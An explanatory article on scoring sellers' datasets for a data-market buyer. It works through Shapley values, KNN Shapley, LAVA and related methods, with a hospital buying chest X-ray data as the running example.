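# Scoring Sellers' Data by Its Usefulness to a Buyer: KNN Shapley, LAVA and the Alternatives

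## The buyer's problem and the Shapley value

Data valuation is a branch of machine-learning research that measures how much a single training example, or a whole dataset, improves a model's performance. Much of this work is aimed at data markets, where a buyer wants data for a prediction task and several sellers hold datasets that might be useful. The buyer would like to know which datasets will help most before paying for any.

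Suppose a hospital wants a model to spot COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It has 100 suitable X-rays, too few to train a reliable model, and a dozen other institutions each offer several thousand. Some of those collections come from similar patients and contain plenty of COVID-19 cases. Others show mostly healthy chests, contain many near-identical images of a few people, or have careless labels. The hospital can afford two or three of the collections. Markets of this sort are starting to appear. In November, Deans (2026) reported in *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides* on Harbor Health Cloud, a project to make imaging data from different institutions usable together. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, backs the project.

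The hospital's model would learn from a training set, a collection of examples that each pair an input (here an X-ray) with a label, the correct answer (COVID-19 or not). Sellers' data would go into this set. The hospital's own 100 X-rays are the query set, the examples it uses to score sellers' data. A query set may or may not have labels, and many papers call a labelled one a validation set. A test set is a separate batch of held-out examples, not used in scoring, that the hospital uses at the end to check whether the high-scoring data produced a better model. Reusing the query set for this check would make the scores look more reliable than they are, because the hospital would have chosen its data for doing well on those same images.

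Many scoring methods also need a way to compare images. Raw pixels work poorly for this because X-rays of the same chest from two machines can differ at nearly every pixel. Researchers usually pass each image through a pretrained neural network and use the list of numbers it outputs, called an embedding. Similar images tend to get nearby embeddings. Lu, Amiri and Raskar (2024) turn every image into 512 numbers this way in *Data Measurements for Decentralized Data Markets*, which studies a buyer much like this hospital. A very simple model, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier, can then label a new X-ray by finding the K training images with the closest embeddings (K might be 5) and taking the most common label among them.

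### Why data is hard to sell

The hospital could ask for every seller's images, train a model on each collection and buy whichever works best. Few sellers would agree, since the hospital could keep a copy. But the hospital has little reason to pay for images that may be useless.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this standoff for information in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962): "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it for free. Economists now call this Arrow's information paradox. Arrow suggested that buyers might go by what information of the same type had been worth in the past, but that they would then buy badly whenever an item was worth different amounts to different people.

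The same training data is usually worth different amounts to different buyers. *Data Market Platforms* (Castro Fernandez, Subramaniam and Franklin, 2020) gives the example of two datasets that differ only in how many values are missing. If both solve a buyer's task equally well, the more complete one is worth no more to that buyer. *Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025), a study of the trade in hospital data in China drawing on fieldwork from 2022 to 2025, found that buyers relied on institutional signals to judge quality they could not verify, roughly as Arrow expected.

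Marketplaces offer partial remedies. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022) lists free samples, trial periods, live demos and "sandboxes", where a buyer can work with the real data but cannot download it. According to Li, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace*, sellers frequently offer a single free example as a preview, but the hospital can learn little about 5,000 other X-rays from one. If the buyer instead sends the query set and the model to the seller and asks for a score, the buyer exposes private material and the seller can inflate the result, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecDVA*.

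### The utility function and the Shapley value

Even without the standoff, somebody who could see all the data would need a definition of "worth". Most methods start from a utility function $v$, which assigns a number to any subset $S$ of the available training data. This number is usually the accuracy, on the query set, of a model trained on $S$. It therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the query set and the performance measure, so a dataset that is worthless for one model or task can be valuable for another.

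A utility function scores groups of data, while the buyer wants a score for each member. Scoring each dataset on its own ignores overlap: two sellers with the same images would both look excellent, although the second adds nothing to the first. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players, deals with this by averaging. Imagine the players joining a group one at a time, in random order. Each player gets credit for the change in utility at the moment of joining, its marginal contribution, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For $N$ players who make up the full set $D$, the value of player $i$ is

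$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the marginal contribution of $i$ to a group $S$ of other players. The binomial coefficient counts the groups of that size that the other players can form, so dividing by it gives the average contribution at each group size. The factor $1/N$ then averages over the $N$ possible sizes, from an empty group to all the other players. A player can be a single training example, which gives a point score, or a seller's whole dataset, which gives a seller score.

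Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, list the properties that recommend this formula for data:

- The values of all players sum to the utility of the full set (taking the utility of no data as zero).
- Two players who contribute equally to every group get equal values.
- A player who never changes the utility of any group gets zero.
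- Values add across utilities. If a buyer has two tasks, a player's value for the combined utility is the sum of its values for each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four.

### Three sellers, worked by hand

This example adapts one from *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A hospital has 90 query images, of which 30 show pneumonia, 30 a collapsed lung and 30 fluid around the lung. Sellers 1 and 2 hold identical data, which covers pneumonia and collapsed lungs. Seller 3 has only images of fluid. Assume that a trained model gets a query image right if its training data covered the condition shown, and wrong otherwise. The utility is the number of query images the model gets right.

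Seller 1 alone is then worth 60, seller 2 alone 60 and seller 3 alone 30. Sellers 1 and 2 together are still worth 60. Any group that includes seller 3 and at least one of the others is worth 90. Three sellers can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Seller 1 adds | Seller 2 adds | Seller 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
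| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each seller has a Shapley value of 30, and the three values sum to 90. Sellers 1 and 2 split the credit for the 60 images that either could have covered alone.

Leave-one-out, a more obvious score that takes less computation, is the drop in utility when one player is removed from the full set. Here it gives sellers 1 and 2 nothing, because each can stand in for the other, and gives seller 3 its 30. The scores sum to 30, which leaves two thirds of the utility unassigned. Leave-one-out therefore fails the sum condition, though it satisfies the other three properties. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, the paper that made the Shapley value popular for training data, omit the sum condition and write that the other three properties fix the formula up to a constant, but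 leave-one-out is a counterexample.

In the second half of Wang and colleagues' example, each seller covers a different one of the three conditions. Each then adds 30 correct images whatever order the sellers join in, so all three again have a Shapley value of 30. The scores are the same as in the table, but the right purchase may differ. A hospital that can afford two sellers does equally well with any pair in the new case. In the original case, it gets 90 images right with sellers 1 and 3 but only 60 with sellers 1 and 2.

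### What the computation costs

The example needed the utility of seven groups, which would mean training a model for each. With $N$ players there are $2^N$ groups, counting the empty one. Five sellers require about 30 trainings, which is manageable, but 22 sellers require about four million. For 1,000 individual images, the number of trainings has 302 digits.

Ghorbani and Zou's method, Data Shapley, replaces the full average with a sample. It draws a random order of the training examples, adds them one at a time, retrains the model after each addition and records the change in the performance score. It repeats this with new random orders until the averages settle. Because an added example matters less as the training set grows, the method stops partway through an order once the score is close to that of the full dataset, and counts all later contributions in that order as zero. This procedure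 is called truncated Monte Carlo Shapley. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, small enough to compute the exact values, the correlation between the estimated and exact values was between 0.984 and 0.995.

That is good evidence that sampling works on tiny problems, but it leaves the cost of large ones. Jia and colleagues give the number of orders that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every value, except with probability $\delta$:

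$$T = \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here $r$ is the width of the range in which one example's contribution can fall. With 1,000 examples, $r = 1$, an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 53,000 orders, or 53 million trainings. Even that precision would not be enough to rank the examples. If the utility is accuracy, the 1,000 values sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.001, a tenth of the permitted error. In practice people stop far earlier, because real contributions usually vary much less than this worst-case bound allows. Still, anyone using a large model needs a shortcut. Ghorbani and Zou tried taking a single gradient step per example instead of retraining, and the correlation with the slower method ranged from about 0.6 on some image tasks to 0.97 on synthetic data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* goes further, with an implementation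 that is as fast as ordinary training if there is enough GPU memory. For K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, Jia and colleagues found an exact calculation that needs little more than sorting the training examples by distance.

Treating whole datasets as players keeps $N$ small, and Ghorbani and Zou tried this too. Using records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, they valued 22 health centres by how much each centre's patient data helped predict cancer. For colon cancer, Nottingham's value was clearly negative, meaning that its data made the model worse on average. They suspect the cause was Nottingham's patient mix. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer overall, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly.

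The same experiment repeated the valuation for ten cancers with three types of model and compared the rankings of the centres. The rankings from logistic regression and random forests agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of about 0.52. The average was 0.32 between logistic regression and K-nearest neighbours, and the correlation was negative for one cancer. A hospital that scores sellers with one model and then trains another should expect the ranking to carry over only in part.

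### Three uses for one score

The literature applies scores like these to three jobs, and a method can be good at one and poor at another.

One job is dividing a payment among sellers who have already pooled their data, once the buyer has trained a model and paid for it. Jia and colleagues had this in mind, and their example was a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted records, a buyer trains on a subset of them, and the money goes to the patients. The four properties suit this job well, since they resemble what contributors would ask of a fair split. Even so, Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, and turning scores into payments raises further problems.

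A buyer has to choose which points to buy before training on them. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DAVED*, argue that valuation methods are great for attributing influence after training but unsuited to this choice. One reason is that a selection tuned to a small labelled query set can overfit to it. Another, shown by the three-seller example, is that credit for past groups is not enough to determine which combination of sellers to buy from. Wang and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about the utility function, a rule that compares two datasets by Shapley values alone can do no better than guessing.

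The hospital's most immediate job is to rank the sellers so that it knows whom to approach. It needs one number per seller, and the order of the numbers must match how useful the datasets would turn out to be. The numbers do not need to divide value fairly among the sellers.

Data Shapley retrains a model on mixtures of everyone's examples, so it needs all the data it scores in one place. Methods with this requirement are called centralized, and Lu, Amiri and Raskar count most current work on data valuation among them. The requirement matters little for sharing a payment, since the data has usually changed hands already. But it brings back Arrow's paradox for ranking sellers, because the hospital can run the method only if the sellers hand over their images before the sale or both sides trust a third party to hold them.

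## Choosing the buyer's query set

The hospital's choice of query images affects every score. If all 100 images come from one scanner, the scores will tend to favour sellers with a similar scanner. The hospital has to decide how closely the images should resemble those of its future patients, whether to label them, which embedding to use and how many images it needs.

### Matching the data the model will meet

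Most methods assume the query set is a sample of the data the model will see in use. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) explicitly assumes that the buyer's reference set has the same distribution as the eventual test data. Lu, Amiri and Raskar make the same assumption for their summary measures. This assumption can easily fail. If the hospital takes its 100 X-rays from the intensive care unit but plans to use the model in outpatient clinics, the scores will show which sellers' data suits intensive care. *Eigen-Value* (2025) proposes adding a small computation to existing valuation methods to favour data likely to help outside the training domain. A hospital that already knows where it will use the model would usually do better to collect examples from there.

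Labels must also mean the same thing in the seller's data and the buyer's query set. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) studies an extreme mismatch. Its query images had ordinary labels, but its training images had "complementary" labels, which name a class the image does not belong to, so "truck" on a training image meant "not a truck". The paper used LAVA's score, which rates a training example by its effect on the distance between the two datasets, to look for wrongly labelled training images. With ten classes, the score did no better than chance when 10% of the labels were wrong. Below that rate it did worse than chance, tending to rate wrongly labelled images above correct ones. Hospitals will rarely disagree this badly, but one may record pneumonia only after a laboratory test and another on a radiologist's first impression.

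### Labelled or unlabelled

KNN Shapley and LAVA need a labelled query set, because KNN Shapley checks whether a query image's nearest training images share its label, and LAVA compares the groups of images under each label. The summary measures of Lu, Amiri and Raskar use only embeddings, so they do not need labels. DAVED, which picks seller points to reduce the expected error on the buyer's inputs, does not need them either. Li and colleagues tested a selection method for a buyer with 50 unlabelled examples and 1,000 training points to choose from.

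Without labels for its own X-rays, the hospital can check whether a seller's X-rays look similar, but not whether the seller labelled them carelessly. DAVED assumes that inputs and labels are related in the same way for sellers and buyer, and Lu, Huang and colleagues call the problem intractable without that assumption.

The cost of labels depends on the task. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of 1,000 crowdsourced labels at $12, a low price for labeling everyday photographs. A radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray costs far more.

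A buyer could instead use its labelled examples to train a model. Just and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on 500 labelled examples classified about 25% of other images correctly, and one trained on 10,000 reached about 65%. LAVA, with the same examples as its query set, was much better than either network at finding bad training data. However, Mai and colleagues found that an ordinary fitted classifier matched their own method at spotting wrong labels. A buyer with a few thousand labels should try a simple classifier before assuming that it needs a valuation method.

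### Choosing an embedding

The embedding determines which X-rays count as similar. *Targeted synthetic data generation for tabular data via hardness characterization* (2024) cites a 2021 finding that KNN Shapley could replace Data Shapley in tasks such as finding wrong labels, but only when it used features from pretrained image networks. Lu, Amiri and Raskar used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and suggest that specialised markets could use medical models instead.

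Just and colleagues trained their embedding network on the query set itself. That is reasonable with 10,000 labelled images, and they found that the choice of network made little difference. Training on the query set would be a poor choice for the hospital, because a network trained on 100 X-rays would probably learn very little, and its embeddings would distort every distance the scores depend on.

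The hospital should fix the embedding and all other processing steps before it looks at any scores, and every seller should use the same ones. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) shows that changing only how missing table entries were filled in substantially changed the values and ranks of the same data points. This happened with all four valuation methods tested, including Data Shapley and leave-one-out.

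### How many examples

Published sizes run from a single query example to 10,000, largely because the methods use the query set for different things.

Lu, Amiri and Raskar varied the query set from 10 to 10,000 images, using 20 image datasets and giving each seller 5,000 images. Their measures were fairly stable for most datasets after about 100 query images. The measures summarise the whole query set by the centre of its embeddings and the ten directions in which they vary most, and averages of this kind settle quickly. The experiment shows only that the measures stop changing as query images are added, and a stable measure can still be a poor guide to which data will help.

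LAVA needs more query examples because it matches individual training examples to individual query examples and also compares the two sets class by class. Just and colleagues used 10,000 labelled query images in their main tests, then tried smaller query sets on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a quarter of which had wrong labels. LAVA found nearly as many of the errors with 5,000 query images, but they report that detection fell by more than half with 2,000, 500 or 200. That cannot hold at every cut-off, because they also report that with 2,000 query images the lowest-scoring half of the data contained 80% of the errors, while a random half would contain 50%. The loss must be worst among the very lowest scores.

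Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) compared LAVA with their own method, KAIROS, on film reviews. They replaced words at random in 20% of the training reviews and counted how many of the damaged reviews were in the lowest-scoring fifth. LAVA needed 9,000 query reviews to find 77% of them, and KAIROS needed 30. KAIROS scores a training example mainly by its average similarity to the query examples, minus its average similarity to the other training examples. An average over 30 examples can be a fair estimate, whereas the optimal transport distance between samples, which LAVA uses, can converge very slowly when the embeddings have many dimensions. The comparison used one dataset and one artificial kind of damage, and the inventors of KAIROS ran it.

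Lu, Huang and colleagues recommend using only 1 to 8 query points per purchase with DAVED. In their tests on synthetic data, hospital-stay records and X-rays for estimating children's bone age, prediction error generally rose with batch size. DAVED selects the few seller points that most improve the predictions for particular inputs. Ten well-chosen X-rays may help a great deal with one patient's image, but the same ten cannot be the best choice for each of a hundred different patients.

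| Method | What the query set is for | Labels | Reported sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary measures | Describing the buyer's data as a whole | No | Stable after about 100 |
| LAVA | Matching examples, class by class | Yes | 10,000 in the main tests; 5,000 nearly as good; 2,000 or fewer much worse |
| KAIROS | Averaging similarity to the buyer's data | Yes | 300 in most tests; 30 enough in one |
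| DAVED | Predicting particular inputs | No | 1 to 8 per purchase |

The hospital wants a general model for future patients, so DAVED's advice does not suit it well, because following that advice would mean a new purchase for every few patients. Its 100 X-rays are enough for summary measures but only half the smallest set on which Just and colleagues tried LAVA. The LAVA and KAIROS figures also come from tests of how well the methods find damaged examples. Ranking whole sellers may need fewer query examples, since errors in individual scores partly average out, or more if the sellers are close in quality.

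### Overfitting a small labelled query set

With a small labelled query set, a buyer may choose data that suits those examples and little else. If the hospital had only one labelled X-ray, for example, the best-scoring data would be whatever led a model to classify that image correctly.

Lu, Huang and colleagues turn this worry into a theorem. They compare two ways of choosing which seller points to buy within a budget. One choice, $\hat{w}$, gives the lowest error on the labelled query set. The other, $w^*$, gives the lowest error on the test inputs, which the buyer could find only by knowing the answers. They assume that the labels are a linear function of the features plus random noise, that query, test and seller data all come from the same distribution, and that there are many seller points. Then, in the worst case,

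$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\hat{w}) - L(w^*)\right] \gtrsim \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n_{\text{val}}}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error on the test inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, $d$ is the number of features, and $n_{\text{val}}$ is the number of labelled query examples. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor".

If sellers offer enough points, some purchase will produce a model that fits almost any pattern in the query labels, including the noise. Picking the purchase with the lowest query error then amounts to fitting $d$ coefficients to $n_{\text{val}}$ noisy labels. A buyer who bought nothing and trained only on the query set would have an error of the same order.

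With 512-dimensional embeddings and 100 labelled examples, $d/n_{\text{val}}$ is 5.12, so the extra error would be about five times the noise variance, ignoring the constant. With the 48 features of the hospital-stay records, the ratio would be 0.48. The hospital would need more than 1,000 labelled X-rays to reach that ratio with 512-dimensional embeddings.

A worst-case bound like this shows only that selection by query error goes this badly on some problem, so 5.12 is not a forecast of the hospital's error. In the formal version, the worst case ranges over the sellers' features as well as the rule behind the labels, so it includes sellers whose data is unusually awkward. The result also concerns squared error in a linear model, while the hospital cares about classification.

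The published proof also has a gap in the hospital's case. One step requires the query examples to reproduce the spread of the features in every direction to within a factor of two. A hundred examples can span at most 100 of the 512 directions, so they cannot do this unless the embeddings lie in a space with far fewer dimensions. The underlying concern remains, because a linear model with more coefficients than labelled examples is underdetermined.

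It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to KNN Shapley and LAVA. Lu, Huang and colleagues argue that buying the highest-scoring points implicitly minimises the query error. But KNN Shapley scores points one by one instead of searching for the best combination, so it has less room to fit noise, and LAVA does not measure a model's error at all. In their experiments, some of the methods that needed labelled examples did worse than random selection when given 100 of them. KNN Shapley beat random selection on the hospital-stay records but did slightly worse than random on the bone-age X-rays, which had 512-dimensional embeddings. The theorem would suggest this pattern, but two datasets are weak evidence.

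Ranking a dozen sellers carries much less risk of overfitting than picking individual images from a pool of 60,000, because there are far fewer options, but some overfitting remains. Suppose the hospital trained one model per seller and all twelve models had a true accuracy of 80%. Measured on 100 query images, each model's accuracy would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the models' mistakes were independent, the highest score would average about 86% by luck alone. In practice the models would often miss the same images, which would reduce the effect.

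### Noise in the query images

Before sending query examples to a platform, a buyer might blur them or add random noise to protect patients. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, tested how noise affects KNN Shapley by adding Gaussian noise to the features of the query examples and leaving the training data unchanged. On a synthetic two-class dataset and on records of credit card defaults, the training points' values moved towards zero as the noise grew. The average value fell, the spread narrowed and fewer points had positive values.

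This happens because of how KNN Shapley assigns credit. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that, for a single query example, distance affects the score only through the order of the training points from nearest to farthest. Moving the query example slightly can change this order and shift credit from one training point to another. Over many query examples, this spreads the credit more evenly.

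Shen and colleagues classify query examples by the labels of their five nearest training points. A query example is near the boundary between the classes if those labels are mixed, and away from it if they mostly agree. In tests with a single query example, noise pulled the values close to zero when the example was near the boundary, but narrowed their range only slightly when it was not. The number of positive values did not change in either case.

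The number of positive values did change with two query examples from different classes. A training point then typically helps with one example and hurts with the other, so a change in the order of neighbours can change its total from positive to negative. The number fell by about 700 when neither example was near the boundary, and by roughly 500 and 300 in the other two combinations. Shen and colleagues conclude that boundary examples mainly cause the narrower spread, and that the others mainly cause the loss of positive values.

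They also propose a correction that averages each training point's score separately over the boundary and non-boundary query examples. It stretches each group of averages until its spread matches the spread without noise, combines the two groups, and adds a constant so that the share of positive values also matches. They tried it on the synthetic data and six real datasets. Four of these cover speech sounds, computer activity, newsgroup posts and credit card defaults, and the other two are the standard benchmarks Planes2D and Pol. All six have two classes, and none contains images.

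The correction can't be computed without the scores on the clean query set, because the stretching factors and the constant come from them. A buyer who has those scores can use them directly. The corrected scores closely match the clean ones in spread and in the number of positive values, but the method sets those two quantities to match, so this is weak evidence that it recovers the right value for each point.

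For ranking sellers, the order of the scores matters more than the number of positive values, but the study does not report whether noise changes that order. Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the ranking, but reordering neighbours could. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) found that some training points with positive values still harm the model, so a seller with many positive points is not necessarily a good one.

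### Checking that the ranking holds

The hospital can test how much its ranking depends on the particular 100 X-rays it collected. This takes little compute with KNN Shapley, because the value of a training point on a whole query set is the sum of its values on each query example (*Threshold KNN-Shapley*, 2023). Some versions use the average, which gives the same ranking. With twelve sellers of 5,000 images each, the hospital computes one table of values with 60,000 rows (training images) and 100 columns (query X-rays). It then draws 100 columns at random, allowing repeats, averages them, and ranks the sellers again. It can do this a thousand times without recomputing any distances.

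If one seller comes first in 950 of the 1,000 rankings, the choice of query images probably did not decide the result. If three sellers keep swapping places at the top, the hospital should treat them as tied and choose among them by price or label quality. When several X-rays come from the same patient, the hospital should resample patients rather than images, or the ranking will look more stable than it is.

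LAVA requires a new optimal transport calculation for each new query set. Just and colleagues needed almost two hours to score 100,000 images against 10,000 query images, so a hundred repeats at that scale would take about eight days. Splitting the query set in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves is a faster test, though each half will give noisier scores than the full set.

Resampling cannot reveal a problem that all the query images share, such as coming from the wrong clinic, and it does not test the hospital's other choices. Scoring the sellers again with a second embedding is a useful check. Removing one seller to see whether the rest keep their order is also useful, since *Eigen-Value* treats large shifts in rank after small changes to the data as a sign of an unreliable method.

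Finally, the hospital should set aside its test images before computing any scores. Lu, Amiri and Raskar used 100 query images and a separate test set of 500, and Zhu and colleagues usually used 300 query images and 10,000 test images. The main LAVA experiments appear to lack this separation. Just and colleagues used 50,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images for training and the other 10,000 as the query set, which left none for an independent test. This does not affect their counts of damaged images found, but it may inflate the accuracy they report after removing low-scoring data.

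With only 100 labelled X-rays, no split works well. A test set of 50 images would measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a very bad purchase, but not to tell two good sellers apart. If the hospital can pay for more labels, many of them should go to the test set.

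## Computing KNN Shapley for a buyer's query

The hospital now has labelled query X-rays and a way to measure similarity, so it can score the sellers' images. KNN Shapley gives each image the Shapley value it would have if the hospital's model were a K-nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier has no training step, because it only stores its examples and looks up the closest ones. Jia and colleagues used this structure to compute the exact value of every training image without going through the groups.

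### The calculation

Take a single query X-ray and pool all the sellers' images into one training set of $N$ images. For any group $S$ of training images, the utility is the share of the $K$ nearest places filled by images with the query's label:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} m_k(S)$$

Here $m_k(S)$ is 1 if the $k$-th nearest image in the group has the right label, and 0 otherwise. If $K$ is 5 and three of the five nearest images have the right label, the utility is 0.6. If $K$ is 1, the utility averaged over all query images is the classifier's accuracy.

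The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the distance from the query's embedding to every training image's embedding. Number the training images from 1 (nearest) to $N$ (farthest), and let $m_i$ be 1 if image $i$ has the query's label and 0 otherwise.
2. Give the farthest image the value $s_N = m_N/N$.
3. Work inward one image at a time, from image $N-1$ to image 1, using the formula below.
4. Repeat for every query image, and average the values each training image receives.

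$$s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

Two adjacent images in the list therefore get different values only if one has the right label and the other has a wrong one. Averaging in step 4 gives the exact Shapley value for the whole query set, because the Shapley value of a sum of utilities is the sum of their Shapley values.

Step 1 requires the query's label and a single list of every seller's embeddings and labels. KNN Shapley is therefore centralized, although sellers don't have to share their X-rays.

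### Five images, worked by hand

Suppose a query X-ray shows pneumonia (label A), and the sellers have five images between them. From nearest to farthest, their labels are A, B, A, A and B, where B means a healthy chest. With $K = 2$, the calculation starts from the farthest image:

| Image | Label | $m_i$ | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (farthest) | B | 0 | 0/5 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0 + (1 − 0)/2 × 2/4 | 0.25 |
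| 3 | A | 1 | 0.25 + (1 − 1)/2 × 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.25 + (0 − 1)/2 × 2/2 | −0.25 |
| 1 (nearest) | A | 1 | −0.25 + (1 − 0)/2 × 1/1 | 0.25 |

The values sum to 0.5. This is the utility of the full set, because one of the two nearest images has the right label.

Image 2 has a negative value because it takes a place among the two nearest that an image with the right label could have filled. Without it, the two nearest images would be 1 and 3, and the utility would rise from 0.5 to 1. Images 3 and 4 are not among the two nearest in the full set, so leave-one-out would give them a value of zero. Their KNN Shapley values are positive because the method also counts groups in which some of the closer images are missing.

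An image can get a negative value even if its label is correct. Image 2 could be a pneumonia case that a seller mislabelled, or a healthy chest that happens to look like this query. In the second case it would probably earn positive values on healthy query images, and its average over all the queries might well be positive. Jia and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a test on photographs of dogs and fish. The fish photographs received lower values overall, probably because fish turned up among the nearest neighbours of dog queries more often than dogs did among those of fish queries.

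### Why the recursion holds

Suppose one of two images next to each other in the list, $i$ or $i+1$, is added to any group of the other images. If the group already has $K$ or more images closer to the query than both, the choice makes no difference, because neither will be among the nearest $K$. If it has fewer, either image would take the same place, since no other image lies between them, and the two resulting utilities differ by $(m_i - m_{i+1})/K$.

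The difference between the two Shapley values is therefore $(m_i - m_{i+1})/K$ multiplied by the chance that fewer than $K$ closer images are present. The Shapley value averages over random orders of joining, so the number of the $i-1$ closer images that have already joined is equally likely to be any of the $i$ values from 0 to $i-1$. Fewer than $K$ are present in $K$ of these cases (or in all $i$, if $i$ is smaller than $K$), so the chance is $\min(K,i)/i$. Jia and colleagues reach the same fraction by simplifying a sum of binomial coefficients.

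For images 4 and 5 in the example, three images are closer to the query. The number of those three already present is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and only 0 or 1 leaves room among the nearest two. The gap between the values of images 4 and 5 is therefore half of 1/2, or 0.25.

The farthest image gets a place only if it is one of the first $K$ to join, which has probability $K/N$. It then adds $m_N/K$ to the utility, so the starting value is $(K/N)(m_N/K) = m_N/N$.

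Jia and colleagues note as a caveat that the formula gives the same value to all the images with the right label among the nearest $K+1$. This happens because the fraction $\min(K,i)/i$ is 1 in the steps between these nearest images. If $K$ is 5, a near-copy of the query and the sixth-closest X-ray score equally on that query, provided both have the right label.

### What it costs

Sorting $N$ distances takes steps proportional to $N \log N$, and the inward pass takes only $N$ more. Jia and colleagues timed the calculation on a server for a single query image with $K = 1$. It took 0.78 seconds for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, 11 seconds for a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and 203 seconds for ten million photographs from Flickr. With 60,000 training images and 100 query images, the hospital would need little more than a minute on the same machine once it had the embeddings.

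Jia and colleagues also show that a buyer who can accept an error of $\varepsilon$ in each value needs only the nearest $K^* = \max(K, 1/\varepsilon)$ images for each query, with $1/\varepsilon$ rounded up. The buyer sets the value of image $K^*$ and everything farther away to zero, then works inward as before. The error stays within $\varepsilon$ because the value of an image at position $i \ge K$ is at most $1/i$ in magnitude. The differences in value among the nearest $K^*$ images stay exact, so their ranking does too. With $K = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the buyer needs the 100 nearest images for each query.

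An error of 0.01 is large compared with most of the values, though. If all 60,000 images had the query's label, each would have an exact value of 1/60,000, but the shortcut would give them all zero. The error is tiny for each image, but a seller with 5,000 images would lose its entire score. The full calculation is fast at this scale, so a buyer comparing sellers has little reason to use the shortcut.

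For much larger collections, Jia and colleagues combine the shortcut with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar images into the same buckets so that a search can skip the rest. This made the calculation three to five times faster at an error tolerance of 0.1. But building the buckets also takes time, and Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, calculate that hashing saves time overall only when the query examples far outnumber the training examples. The hospital is in the opposite situation.

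### Choosing K

The choice of $K$ matters less than it might seem. Beyond position $K$, the factors $1/K$ and $K/i$ in the formula multiply to $1/i$, and $K$ drops out. Changing $K$ from 5 to 10 can therefore change the values of only the nine nearest images for each query. The five images from the example show the pattern:

| Image | Label | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
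| 2 | B | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| 3 | A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The nearest images tend to have the largest values, so the effect on a small seller with a few very relevant images could still be noticeable. Jia and colleagues suggest picking the $K$ at which the nearest-neighbour classifier is about as accurate as the model the buyer intends to use. Trying several values of $K$ takes almost no extra time, because the buyer sorts the distances only once.

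The embedding has far more influence because it determines the order of the whole list. Since only the order counts, noise in the query images can shift the values, as Shen and colleagues found, and the method assigns credit even when no seller's data resembles the query. If no seller has an X-ray like the hospital's, the nearest X-rays still share the same total credit as if they were almost identical to it.

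### Fixing the scores for small groups

Several variants change the utility function, some to address a flaw in the original. The original utility always divides by $K$, even when a group has fewer than $K$ images. With $K = 5$, a group containing only one image, correctly labelled, gets a utility of 0.2, although a classifier using that group would give the right answer with full confidence. Adding a wrongly labelled image to such a small group does not lower its utility.

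Wang and Jia divide by the number of images that vote, and set the utility of an empty group to the accuracy of a random guess. The calculation is still exact and still takes $N \log N$ steps. In the example, with two classes and $K = 2$, the values become 0.2, −0.425, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.175. The healthy chest at position 5 used to score zero and is now negative, because it dilutes the vote in a small group. In tests on finding mislabelled data, this version did better than the original on most datasets. It is probably the best default for a buyer who wants the basic method.

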